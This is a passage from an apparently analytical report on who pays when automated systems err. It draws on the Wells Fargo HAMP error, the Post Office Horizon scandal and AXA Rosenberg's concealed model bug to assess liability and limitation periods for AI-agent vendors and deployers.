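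Their evidence includes a December 2018 email in which Conduent told AIG that Texas intended to amend its lawsuit. More than a month later, Texas was still telling Conduent that it would much prefer not to amend it. On 18 February 2026, a new judge in the Delaware Superior Court decided that a jury should hear the matter and refused to rule for Conduent without a trial (*Conduent State Healthcare, LLC v. AIG Specialty Insurance Company*). The court had not yet set a trial date. Most of the other insurers have settled.

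Conduent may have had another motive for avoiding the word "fraud". One of its witnesses told the first jury that the company "couldn't be seen as having settled a Texas Medicaid fraud claim". That would make sense for a business that depends on government contracts, although AIG says there is no evidence that Conduent acted on any such concern.

The 2008 audit did not stop the contractor from winning public work, as Texas signed the $759 million contract afterwards. The contractor lost that contract in 2014, but it is harder to establish how much other government business it lost because of the affair. Texas gave the work to Accenture, which had been Xerox's subcontractor and had run the payment system since 2004. The state also planned to split the contract into as many as five parts, so that it could dismiss one supplier without disrupting the whole programme. A deployer that gives all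 its payments, approvals and records to a single vendor's agent would have the same difficulty replacing that vendor.

### If an AI agent had approved the braces

An AI agent could have opened every file. The clerks skipped the X-rays because they weren't trained to read them and the company paid them for speed. Neither reason applies to a model that can interpret images in seconds, but someone still has to tell the agent to look. If the vendor had built the clerks' procedure into an agent, the agent would have approved every complete file that scored 26 or more, as the clerks did, only faster. A vendor that charges per completed request would also have the same incentive as a clerk paid per claim.

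Dentists would have adapted to the agent too. Tests like DELEGATE-52 and APEX-Accounting measure the mistakes that agents make with honest documents, but an agent that hands out public money will get applications from people who have learned what it accepts. Its error rate could therefore be much higher after two years than in a trial, even if the software doesn't change.

The big difference is the cost of reviewing past approvals. A dentist who spent five minutes on each of the 149,164 approvals in the federal audit would need more than six years of full-time work, which is why the auditors relied on a sample of 106. If a second AI system could re-examine a file for 50 cents, reviewing them all would cost about $75,000. Texas could have done that every year and asked a dentist to check the cases where the two systems disagreed, plus a few where they agreed, in case both had missed the same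 errors.

That depends on what the log contains. An entry stating that the agent reviewed the X-rays is about as reliable as the online instructions in which the contractor said the same of its dentist. The log would have to include the images. WFAA also had help from a former employee who knew how the office worked and was willing to describe it on television. Fewer people could do that if an agent did the reviews, so more would depend on somebody reading the log.

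## Wells Fargo and the Post Office: when outsiders paid first

Texas had the right to inspect its contractor's work, but people outside an organisation usually have no right to inspect the software that makes decisions about them. At the US bank Wells Fargo, a faulty calculation denied help to borrowers who were about to lose their homes. At Britain's Post Office, faulty accounts made the people who ran its branches look like thieves. Both groups bore the losses for years before anyone compensated them.

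### How Wells Fargo refused borrowers who qualified

In 2009 the US Treasury started the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) to keep struggling borrowers in their homes. A modification typically cut the monthly mortgage payment to 31% of the borrower's income. A bank that joined had to compare what it would earn from the loan with and without the modification. If the modified loan was worth more, the bank had to offer the borrower a trial modification.

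The calculation included attorneys' fees for foreclosure, which HAMP capped. According to the borrowers' *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021), Wells Fargo's software added the cap to the actual fees. If the cap was $2,000 and the lawyers had charged $1,500, for example, the software would have used $3,500. The inflated figure sometimes made a borrower who qualified appear ineligible.

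Wells Fargo never charged customers the inflated fees, so the error did not appear on anyone's statement, and borrowers saw only a refusal. According to Gibbs Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019), Debora Granja, a Californian whose husband had lost his job, began applying for a mortgage modification in 2010. The bank's staff first told her that she would easily qualify, then repeatedly said they had lost her paperwork, and around 2012 told her that she did not qualify. The bank foreclosed on the house. Granja could complain about the lost paperwork, but she could not have known about the fee, and the staff answering the phone probably didn't know about it either.

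### What the bank knew in 2013

Wells Fargo first disclosed the error in August 2018, almost five years after its staff noticed it. In its *Consent Order* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that the bank became aware of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect anyone's chance of a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation, but discovered in March 2018 that the correction had failed and it was still refusing people who qualified. Wells Fargo accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

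Borrowers give a harsher account in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021). They allege that employees found the error in August 2013 and reported it to senior managers, and that the bank then hid it, probably to avoid further fines. In May 2016 a different regulator fined the bank $70 million over mortgage failures, including 184 wrong refusals caused by another software error, and lifted restrictions on its business. Admitting to hundreds more refusals then would have been awkward, which gave the bank a motive to hide the error. But if the bank sincerely believed the fee error was harmless, it would also have seen no reason to report it, and no court decided which account was right.

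Even the innocent explanation is worrying for a deployer, because somebody found the fault, asked whether it had hurt anyone and got the answer wrong. Timberline had likewise judged its bug minor. Wells Fargo could have tested its conclusion by rerunning the refused applications with the correct fees. In 2015, about two years after its staff noticed the error, it foreclosed on Alicia Hernandez's condominium in New Jersey. Three years later, it sent her a cheque for about $15,000 and a letter saying that she should have been offered a trial loan modification.

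### Whose software it was

Gibbs Law Group alleges that Wells Fargo built its own tool, even though the government offered banks a free one. A separate lawsuit, described in The Real Deal's *Wells Fargo sued over software ‘error’* (2021), blames proprietary software from Black Knight, which supplies technology to mortgage companies. Both may be partly right because, according to the borrowers' 2021 complaint, the bank replaced its system with a Black Knight application in October 2015. If so, the original error arose in the older system, and related errors continued after the switch until April 2018.

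Wells Fargo agreed to pay each class settlement in full, and no supplier is known to have contributed. If the bank built the original tool itself, it had no supplier to ask. A deployer that builds its own agent on a provider's model would be in much the same position, because model providers promise so little about performance.

The free government tool might have been a useful check, but only if the bank had worked out the fees separately. If the bank had entered the same inflated fee into both systems, both could have produced the same wrong refusal. A deployer that uses a second AI model to review an agent's decisions faces the same risk when both rely on the same faulty data.

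### A count that kept growing

In August 2018 Wells Fargo set aside $8 million for about 625 customers, an average of about $12,800 each, and said it had foreclosed on about 400 of them (Fortune, 2018). By November the count had risen to 870 wrongful refusals and 545 foreclosures, dating back to March 2010 (Fortune, 2018). Later reviews found many more cases.

| Date | Borrowers covered | Money |
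|---|---|---|
| August 2018, first disclosure | About 625, including 400 foreclosures | $8 million set aside |
| November 2018, second disclosure | About 870, including 545 foreclosures | Cheques, usually of $5,000 to $15,000 |
| October 2020, first class settlement | About 510 who lost their homes to the bank | $18.5 million, on top of $15 million already paid |
| January 2022, supplemental settlement | 740 more who lost their homes to the bank | $21.9 million |
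| March 2022, separate class settlement | About 1,830 on whom the bank had not foreclosed | $12 million |
| December 2022, CFPB order | About 3,200 accounts | About $77.2 million in compensation |

The last figure probably includes much of the money in the rows above it, so adding the sums together would count that money twice. Between the first disclosure and the CFPB's order, the number of affected accounts grew about fivefold and the compensation almost tenfold.

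Shortly after the court approved the first settlement, Wells Fargo found 741 more people who had lost their homes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022) records that they fitted the definition of the original class but that the bank had not identified them. The judge told the parties to negotiate a supplemental settlement on the same terms. The first settlement alone would have left out more than half of the people whose homes the bank had taken.

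The $12 million settlement reached its final approval hearing by March 2022, according to the borrowers' lawyers at DannLaw (2022). About $9.1 million was for the borrowers, and most of the rest was for legal fees. A borrower who had sold the home for less than the mortgage debt would get $19,000, and one who had later received a loan modification would get $1,000. Borrowers didn't have to file claims, because the bank already knew who they were and what had happened to their loans.

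Wells Fargo also had to pay a larger sum, which went to the US Treasury rather than to borrowers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, fined it $250 million in September 2021 for failures in its programme for helping borrowers avoid foreclosure and for breaking an earlier order (OCC (2021)). A fine like that gives a bank a reason to improve its software, but it doesn't compensate families who have already moved out.

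### Putting a price on a lost home

The borrowers' legal claim was weaker than the bank's apology might suggest. Wells Fargo had to offer modifications under an agreement with the Treasury, which the borrowers had not signed. Their mortgage contracts allowed the bank to foreclose if they fell behind and did not catch up. In June 2019 the judge dismissed their contract claim for that reason. He let them try again after they produced new evidence, including a letter in which the bank described a modification as a way to bring a loan up to date. They could then argue that the bank had broken a promise to tell them how to cure the default.

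The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020) allowed a nationwide class only for breach of contract, and only for people whose homes Wells Fargo had foreclosed on. Their losses could be measured by their lost equity, which is the value of the home minus the debt on it. The judge refused to let them pursue emotional distress claims as a class because whether the bank's conduct was outrageous might depend on each borrower's circumstances.

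Even the lost equity was disputed, largely because of the delay. Suppose a family would have owed $200,000 under a modified loan, and their house was worth $180,000 at the foreclosure and $300,000 when they sued. They lost no equity if the loss is measured at the foreclosure, but $100,000 if it is measured at the time of the lawsuit. Wells Fargo argued for the earlier date, when many of the houses were worth less than the debt. The borrowers' expert used current prices and added the cost of renting a similar home, minus what the family would have spent on their own home.

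The borrowers' expert estimated that the first group of about 510 had lost $65 million in total. The bank had already paid them $15 million, leaving $50 million outstanding, and they settled for $18.5 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020) calls this a recovery of about 37% of the outstanding amount. After legal fees and expenses, and counting the earlier payments, the borrowers received about 44% of the expert's total loss estimate.

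The settlement may not have been a bad deal for the borrowers. They could have lost at trial, and some might have lost their homes even with a loan modification. James Chambers, a New Jersey borrower, was wrongly refused a modification in 2013 and approved on a later application that year. He then fell behind again, and the bank sold his house in 2018. Nobody can now establish how many others would have kept up their payments. The delay created that uncertainty, and the borrowers bore much of its cost in the settlement.

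The first settlement also set aside $1 million for severe emotional distress. The 121 people who claimed it received $6,700 or $13,400 each. Sixteen class members had not received notice of the deal by the first approval hearing, and four of them turned out to have died.

People harmed by a more recent error may have fewer legal options. In April 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let borrowers pursue Wells Fargo for breach of contract over a different alleged fault, which added improper fees to loan balances, but dismissed their claims under state consumer-protection laws (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). According to WBK's *Federal Court Partially Dismisses Class Action*, the borrowers had described unintentional mistakes and had not alleged that the bank knew of them when it considered their applications. A deployer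 doesn't know about its agent's latent errors either, so similar claims against it could fail for the same reason.

### How Horizon turned faults into debts

In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu-owned company. Self-employed operators known as subpostmasters run most of its branches. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and the subpostmaster counted what was actually there. If Horizon recorded money that had never arrived, the branch appeared to have lost it.

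In October 2015 an operator in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record £8,000 in cash for a smaller outlet. The screen froze, the operator pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The outlet had £8,000 but its accounts showed £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu later found 112 possible cases of the same fault at 88 branches, going back to 2010. Staff had corrected most of the entries, but apparently nobody had noticed that they had the same cause.

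The operators' older standard contract made them liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office expected them to cover almost any shortfall. They had to agree a balance at the end of each accounting period to carry on trading, and many paid the difference from their savings. Some who couldn't afford to pay signed accounts they knew did not match the cash, which left them open to charges of false accounting.

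When an operator paid, the books balanced again and the fault looked like a corrected mistake. The Post Office had received money to cover a loss that might never have happened. Because its own accounts showed no loss, it had little financial reason to look for the cause.

### Why operators could not prove the computer wrong

English law made Horizon's figures hard to dispute. Until 2000, prosecutors relying on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after advice that it was impractical, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The change had a sensible purpose, since having to prove that every till and telephone exchange worked properly would hold up many trials.

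But a branch operator who wanted to produce such evidence needed technical records that Fujitsu held, including its log of known errors. Usually the operator had only the cash in the drawer and a firm belief that Horizon was wrong, and someone who had stolen the money could make much the same claim.

The presumption is also a poor guide to the cases that reach court, because a system can be reliable overall and still be an unsafe basis for accusing someone. If an accounting system were right 99.9% of the time, 12,000 branches with one account a month would still have 144 wrong accounts a year. Most branches would never have one. But investigators look at branches with shortfalls, so wrong accounts would make up far more than 0.1% of the cases they examine.

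The burden of proof could be just as heavy in a civil case. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. Castleton blamed Horizon but could not afford a lawyer. The judge ruled in 2007 that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not, and he went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000. The bill probably discouraged other operators from fighting.

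The operators got the records and expert evidence they needed only after 555 of them sued together. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser decided that, under the older contract, the Post Office had to prove that a shortfall was a real loss for which the operator was responsible. That December, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, he found that the original Horizon software, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its successor was better but still had a significant number of bugs. Faults in both had caused false shortfalls on many occasions. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

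By then the courts had convicted hundreds of operators. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) dates the wrongful convictions to between 1999 and 2015.

### Who has paid for Horizon

The 555 operators settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million in December 2019. About £46 million went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case, leaving roughly £20,000 for each operator. The government later created another scheme for them. Other operators who had covered shortfalls could claim under a separate scheme, and people with quashed convictions could accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for individual assessment.

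By June 2025 the schemes had paid over £1 billion to more than 7,300 people, and payments have continued since. Most of the money comes from taxpayers, because the government is the Post Office's only shareholder. The government's October 2024 budget set aside £1.8 billion. In *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, Hyde (2026) describes a slow and adversarial claims process in which people who had already spent years fighting the Post Office had to argue with it again over what they were owed.

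Fujitsu's European head told a parliamentary committee in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation, but Fujitsu wanted the public inquiry to finish before settling an amount. Around June 2026, more than six years after the judgment on the software, the House of Commons business and trade committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", Morning Star reports. The operators had no contract with Fujitsu, just as the oil company that drilled a dry well had no contract with the maker of the faulty mapping program. A moral obligation sets no deadline for payment, and Fujitsu loses nothing by waiting unless the government or its customers penalize it for the delay.

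Fujitsu's customers have done little to penalise it. In January 2024 the company promised not to bid for new UK government work during the Post Office inquiry, except with existing customers or where the government agreed that it needed Fujitsu's skills. It continued to earn public money from contract extensions, and in 2025 Northern Ireland's government gave it a contract worth about £125 million to replace the land registry's system. The Post Office could not easily stop using Fujitsu's Horizon system, and part of the contract to replace it was still unsigned in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). A supplier whose system runs an organisation's daily business can keep earning from it long after the errors become public, because switching is hard.

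### Finding the people who lost

Wells Fargo's records contained almost everything needed to find its victims. Each refused application had the borrower's name, the fees used and the result, so the bank could recalculate the decision and post a cheque even if the borrower suspected nothing. But this left borrowers dependent on the bank to search properly, and its first searches missed most of them.

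The Horizon records that contained the errors were also the evidence against the operators. A false shortfall looked the same as one caused by carelessness or theft, and an operator's payment looked like an admission. The Post Office could not simply search for wrong entries, because it had treated those entries as correct. Many operators therefore had to come forward and reconstruct losses from years earlier, often without the paperwork. Some had blamed themselves or their staff, and some had pleaded guilty.

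AI agents could produce both kinds of case. An agent that rejects insurance claims would resemble Wells Fargo's tool, provided the deployer keeps the inputs and can rerun old decisions. An agent that decides whether a driver completed a delivery, or whether a cashier's till is short, would be closer to Horizon. If the agent both writes the record and judges the dispute, the only evidence the company will accept is a record that contradicts the person complaining.

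The deployer in the invoice example could end up in the Post Office's position in such a dispute. In April 2026 it asks its suppliers to return $1.4 million, and its evidence is a ledger written by an agent it now knows made mistakes. Some of the payments it wants back may have been correct. A large supplier can check its own bank statements and refuse, but a sole trader who relies on the deployer for most of their income might pay to keep the customer, and the deployer would count the money as a successful recovery.

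A fairer rule would make whoever holds the logs show that a disputed record is right before acting on it. Deployers could object that everyone who owes them money would then dispute the record, and that proving each entry would cost more than it was worth. Requiring a specific reason for doubt, such as a bank statement or a frozen screen, would answer much of this objection. The deployer would then have to produce the logs or drop the claim. The UK's Ministry of Justice asked for views in 2025 on changing the presumption about computer evidence in criminal cases, but deployers could adopt this rule for their own disputes without waiting for the law to change.

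### Losses that money does not repair

A company that overpaid a supplier in 2025 is nearly whole again if it gets the money back with interest in 2026. A mortgage modification was valuable in 2012 because it would have let a family stay in its house. A cheque for $15,000 six years later does not buy the house back, particularly if prices have risen. It also does not undo what followed from the foreclosure. Granja's daughters had to change schools, and she and her husband, who later passed on the bank's apology to her, separated around the time they lost their home.

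Convictions do even more damage. Operators went to prison, lost their businesses and could not get other work, and neighbours believed they had stolen from the village post office. Hyde counts at least seven suicides, and the public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, put the possible number at 13. Quashing a conviction does not undo the years someone lived with it. The £600,000 payment is large compared with most shortfalls, but some recipients lost much more than that in earnings and property, and others died before any offer arrived.

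Time limits can also prevent compensation, although under a discovery rule the limit sometimes runs only from when the victim could have known of the harm. In both cases, the victims' main difficulty was recognizing the harm. The borrowers thought they had failed a fair test, and many operators believed the helpline staff who told them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

People affected by an agent's decision would be more likely to notice an error if the refusal listed the figures used. A borrower probably could not have checked a bank's whole calculation, but a housing adviser who saw many refusals might have wondered why the attorneys' fees kept exceeding HAMP's limit. Disclosure also helps applicants learn what to write, as Texas's dentists did with their score sheets, though that risk seems smaller for a figure the bank supplies itself.

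The safest time to check is before an irreversible step. Wells Fargo eventually paid the first group of about 510 borrowers $33.5 million, or roughly $66,000 per lost home. If an hour's independent review before each foreclosure cost $100, it would have saved the bank money if it caught one wrongful foreclosure in every 660 reviews. On the expert's estimate, each borrower lost about $127,000, so the review would have been worth its cost to everyone concerned if it caught only one in 1,270. A bank that considered only its own payments would therefore check too little, and even less if it expected some of its errors to go undiscovered.

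## AXA Rosenberg: a coding error found and then concealed

Wells Fargo's staff may have sincerely believed their error was harmless. Nobody properly checked whether that was true of the error at AXA Rosenberg, a Californian money manager owned mostly by the French insurer AXA. An employee found the coding error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. Barr Rosenberg, a founder of the firm, told those who knew about it to keep quiet, and clients heard nothing until April 2010.

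The fullest account is the *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms. AXA Rosenberg and its founder settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### A missing conversion

The firm chose shares with a computer model, largely without human involvement. One part of the model rated companies on their earnings and valuation. Another estimated risks, including those common to companies in the same industry or country. An optimiser then weighed the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio for each client.

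In April 2007 the firm began using a new version of the risk part. Some of its figures reached the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages, and the two programmers who linked the parts left out the step that converted them to the same scale. A risk of 5% that arrives as 0.05 counts for a hundredth of what it should. The optimiser therefore gave almost no weight to the common risks, and a portfolio could end up with far too much money in one industry. Nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations did not reveal the error.

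By early 2009 some clients had noticed the effects of the error and were complaining that their portfolios were doing badly and were too concentrated in certain industries. But this was just after the financial crisis, when there were plenty of other explanations for poor results.

### Ten months of silence

An employee found the error while testing the next version of the model, whose results differed unexpectedly from the current version's. Rosenberg, the founder, said the correction could wait until the new version was ready, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) against him. The employee asked whether to tell the chief investment officer, and Rosenberg said no.

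The error stayed secret for about two months. In early September, some of the people who knew about it told a team in London that was already testing the model because clients had complained. Later that month, the firm's investment committee approved a change that fixed the US portfolios, although some members did not know about the error. At an October board meeting, a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive about the error in late November.

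Clients waited another four and a half months to learn of the error. The firm investigated from late December to mid-March and took legal advice on whether it had to disclose the error. Examiners arrived at its offices on 31 March 2010, and it told the SEC at the end of that day. It told clients on 15 April. The firm wrote in its letter, which IEEE Spectrum quotes, that the model had "significantly underrepresented" the common risks. The SEC found that the error had effectively eliminated them from the model.

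In July 2009 the firm had blamed one client's poor results on market volatility, and in August it had told a mutual fund that the disabled risk controls were working. Some of the staff who said this may have believed it, since Rosenberg had kept knowledge of the error to a small group.

AXA Rosenberg required staff to report any failure of risk controls to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel if it cost $25,000 or might cost $100,000. The average affected portfolio lost about $357,000, so staff should have reported the error. But the people who found it worked under the man who had created the model, and only he and a few trusted colleagues had full access to its code. In CBS News' *AXA Rosenberg Paying $242M To Settle Case On Code*, the SEC's enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, says that such firms often keep their models away from compliance staff to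 protect trade secrets.

### How clients got their money back

The error harmed 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them $216.8 million. The firm repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted what the SEC (2011) called a lifetime bar from the securities industry, although the order does not stop him from applying to return. Stempel (2011) reported for Reuters that the firm and Rosenberg agreed to pay another $65 million to investors who had sued.

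Full repayment is rare when an error surfaces years later, and here it happened mostly because a regulator, the SEC, intervened. It required the firm to put the money into escrow within 20 days and pay it out within 60, under a plan that listed each client and the amount due. Clients did not have to find an internal memorandum or prove anything in court.

The SEC could do this because investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the clients' best interests and disclose every important fact. Staying silent about a known error can therefore breach that duty in itself. Timberline owed Mortenson no such duty when it kept quiet about a bug it knew about.

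The firm also had a rich parent, AXA, whose net income for 2010 was €2.7 billion. AXA (2011) told its shareholders that reserves in its half-year accounts already covered the settlement with the SEC. An independent manager losing clients every month might have struggled to pay $242 million.

Finally, the loss was measurable. The economics firm Cornerstone Research estimated how much extra common risk an account had carried each month and how that had affected its return. It applied the result to the money in the account and assumed the client would have reinvested the difference. Fund managers keep records of what each account held, and market prices are easy to look up. Nobody has comparable records of how Wells Fargo's borrowers would have fared with modified loans.

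Whether clients recovered everything depends on how accurate that estimate is. Guam's public pension fund called the $217 million "wholly insufficient" in its lawsuit, according to Courthouse News. Investors had also paid substantial management fees before they learned of the error, as their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser note in *Axa Rosenberg Investor Litigation*. Before legal costs, the $217 million and the $65 million together came to 30% more than Cornerstone's estimate, so most clients had probably recovered nearly all their losses by 2012.

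### How much business the firm lost

AXA Rosenberg managed about $70 billion at the end of 2009 and $29 billion in June 2011. The error may not explain the whole drop, because the firm had already been shrinking for years. Doole (2007), of its London research centre, put its assets at £61.4 billion at the end of 2006, or about $120 billion at the time, so they had fallen by about $50 billion before clients heard about the error. Other firms that invested by computer were shrinking too. According to RealClearMarkets' *Quant Funds Struggle to Revive Boom Times* (2010), the assets of such funds specialising in US shares fell by 61% between 2007 and August 2010.

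Those figures mix withdrawals with changes in share prices. AXA's *Full Year 2010 Earnings* (2011) separates the two and reports that clients withdrew a net €29 billion from AXA Rosenberg during 2010, roughly three-fifths of the assets it managed at the start of the year. The rest of its division took in €9 billion.

Some of those clients might have left anyway. AllianceBernstein, another AXA manager with poor recent results but no such error, lost 13% of its assets to withdrawals in 2010. At that rate, AXA Rosenberg would have lost about €6 billion, which leaves €23 billion attributable to the error and the firm's handling of it. Another estimate gives a lower figure. AXA's *Full Year 2009 Earnings* (2010) shows that clients withdrew a net €19 billion from the whole division in 2009, before the disclosure. If all of that came from AXA Rosenberg and as much would have left again, the error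 explains only €10 billion. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, but neither accounts for the error having caused some of the poor returns.

Some clients' decisions are easier to interpret. Florida's State Board of Administration ended a $400 million mandate because of the error, Professional Pensions reported. InvestmentNews' *Vanguard, Principal latest to ax Axa Rosenberg* (2011) describes how Vanguard removed the firm from three funds and moved two of them to its own computer-driven investment team. Vanguard had evidently not given up on computer-driven investing. It removed the firm from one of those two funds even though it had concluded that the error did not affect that fund.

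Clients learned of the error and the delay in disclosing it at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made them leave. The distinction matters because a firm that discloses an error promptly will lose some clients too. It has a commercial reason to be honest only if hiding the error would lose it more.

### Why silence can look cheaper

A firm that has just found an error can compare the cost of disclosing it now with the cost of being found out later, multiplied by the chance of being found out.

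Suppose an error has cost a firm's clients $10 million. If the firm discloses the error, it repays them, pays a $2 million fine for poor controls and loses $3 million in profit from clients who leave, for a total of $15 million. If it quietly fixes the error and someone finds out later, it owes the same repayment and fine but loses $8 million in profit because more clients leave, for a total of $20 million. If no one finds out, it loses nothing. Staying silent is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 75%.

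| Rules | Cost of disclosing now | Cost of being found out | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine in both cases | $15 million | $20 million | 75% |
| Extra $10 million penalty for concealment | $15 million | $30 million | 50% |
| The same penalty, and no fine for firms that report themselves | $13 million | $30 million | 43% |
| Extra $32 million penalty for concealment, and no fine for firms that report themselves | $13 million | $52 million | 25% |

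To deter a firm that thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty for concealment has to be more than three times what clients lost. The penalties on AXA Rosenberg and its founder came to $27.5 million, about 13% of the clients' loss. Lost business probably cost the firm more. If it charged 0.3% a year, which is only a guess, losing even €10 billion of assets would have cut its annual fees by €30 million.

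The delay in fixing the error also increased the losses. If the losses accumulated evenly, the three to five months between discovery and correction would account for $20 million to $35 million, about as much as the penalties.

Treating the firm as a single decision-maker is also a simplification. Rosenberg owned or controlled 21% of the company and received a share of its fees, and his reputation rested on the model. Disclosure threatened all of that immediately, while the other owners would bear most of any later cost. He and another founder sold their stakes in June 2010, before the settlements, although the price may have reflected their expected cost. A personal ban is a sensible response, but it deters someone like Rosenberg, who was 68 when he was banned, less than someone with a career ahead of them.

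Regulators can also make discovery more likely by rewarding employees who report errors. If five people know about an error and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. The SEC (2012) took no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error and was the first to offer help with the investigation. But the executive came forward after the investigation had begun, so the reward helped the SEC prove its case but did not lead to the error's discovery.

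### Two Sigma and the price of reporting late

In 2025 the SEC acted against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that had left known weaknesses in its models unfixed for four years. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes between 2021 and 2023 that affected 14 live models. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million. Two Sigma repaid the clients that lost money and paid a $90 million penalty, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

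Two Sigma says in InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* that it reported the issue itself in 2023. Yet its penalty was 55% of its clients' losses, about four times the proportion that AXA Rosenberg and its founder paid after hiding an error. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Two Sigma ignored its problem for much longer and might have paid more if it had stayed silent. The AXA Rosenberg case was the SEC's first over an error in such a model, and the agency may have become stricter since. Still, a manager who has just found an error and compares the two fines will see little evidence that reporting it leads to a smaller penalty.

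A firm that must compensate the clients who lost money but cannot reclaim anything from those who gained may owe a large sum even if the error left its clients better off overall. This makes disclosure more expensive for the firm, although the clients who lost money need it just as much.

### What an AI vendor can see before its customers

Vendors of AI agents will often be the first to know about a fault, because many customers use the same version. Suppose an update makes an agent misread one invoice in 1,000, and 500 customers each process 1,000 invoices a month. Each customer makes about one wrong payment a month and will probably treat it as a one-off, if anyone notices it. The vendor's logs contain about 500 a month, all with the same cause. The vendor can also fix the agent for every customer overnight, leaving them no new mistakes to notice.

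Having many customers makes it harder for a vendor to keep a fault completely secret. If each of 100 customers has a 5% chance of finding the fault, it is almost certain that at least one will. But the vendor can refund that customer privately, and the other 99 may never hear about it, so the risk to its reputation may not deter the vendor from hiding the fault.

The usual liability cap also encourages silence, because once the deployer's loss reaches the cap, the vendor owes no more under the contract if the loss grows. In the invoice example, disclosing the fault at that point would cost the vendor $240,000. A court might set the cap aside and make the vendor pay the full $760,000 for hiding the fault, but silence still has the lower expected cost if the chance of that is below about 32%. To get such a ruling, the deployer has to find the error, learn that the vendor knew and win the case.

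This leaves out lost customers, and many vendors would disclose a fault anyway because they want to be honest or expect an employee to talk. But most have no fiduciary duty to their customers, and no examiner is likely to inspect them. A contract can require the vendor to report known faults, but AXA Rosenberg's staff ignored a similar rule because the founder told them to. The duty to report would be harder to evade if the staff who monitor errors reported to someone outside the team that built the agent, and if that person could notify customers without the team's permission.

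## Time limits and the European Union's new product liability rules

A vendor that keeps quiet about a fault for long enough may owe nothing, because the deployer's right to sue has expired. The limitation period, the time allowed for bringing a legal claim, can start at delivery, at the error or at its discovery. For errors that surface months later, the period's starting date often matters more than its length.

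### Four years from delivery

For sales of goods in the US, the time limit usually runs from delivery, even if the buyer does not know the goods are defective. Under section 2-725 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which New York has enacted (New York State Senate, *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale*, 2014), a buyer has four years to sue for breach of warranty. The contract can shorten this period to as little as one year but cannot extend it.

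A time limit can end a claim before anyone could have brought it. Case notes published by the Hawaii State Legislature describe a warranty claim over asbestos that expired no later than four years after the victim's last exposure, although asbestos diseases typically take decades to appear.

Suppose the vendor in the invoice example delivered its agent on 1 February 2025, and the deployer finds the error in April 2026. The deployer has until early 2029 to sue. But if the contract shortened the period to one year, the claim expired at the start of February 2026, when the agent was still overpaying suppliers and two months before anyone noticed.

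The rule suits a machine that is already faulty when it arrives, but a subscription agent can work well for years and then start making errors after an update. If a court treated February 2025 as the only delivery, the deadline to sue over an overpayment in March 2029 would have passed before the overpayment happened. The deployer could reasonably argue that each renewal or update was a new delivery, although the code's drafters had in mind goods that arrive once.

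An exception applies when a warranty explicitly extends to future performance and the buyer has to wait for that performance to discover the breach. The time limit then starts when the buyer discovers the breach or should have. In one case in the Hawaiian case notes, a court treated a merchant's promise that an artwork was authentic as this kind of warranty. Sierra's and OpenAI's warranties last for the whole contract, so a deployer could argue that they qualify too. If they do, the deployer in the example would have until April 2030 to sue, or April 2027 if the contract allowed only one year. But courts tend to read the exception narrowly, and a vendor would say that a promise to match the manual is not explicit enough. A deployer can avoid this dispute by having the contract state that the warranty covers the agent's future performance.

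### Whether a hosted agent counts as goods

All of this assumes that an AI agent counts as goods. The judges in *Mortenson* applied the code to Timberline's program, which came on diskettes. A hosted agent runs on the vendor's computers, and the deployer gets access instead of a copy, so a court might well call it a service. US courts have not settled the question.

If the agent is a service, the state's ordinary contract law applies. New York allows six years from the breach, and each overpayment could count as a separate breach. The deployer in the example would then have until February 2031 to sue over the first overpayment and until March 2032 to sue over the last. So a deployer that discovers errors late may be better off if its agent counts as a service rather than goods. But the code's one-year minimum would no longer protect it. New York lets the parties agree in writing to a period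 shorter than six years, although a court can reject one it finds unreasonable.

### When the time starts at discovery

A discovery rule starts the limitation period when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm. US states commonly apply this rule to fraud and often to professional malpractice, but less often to contracts between businesses.

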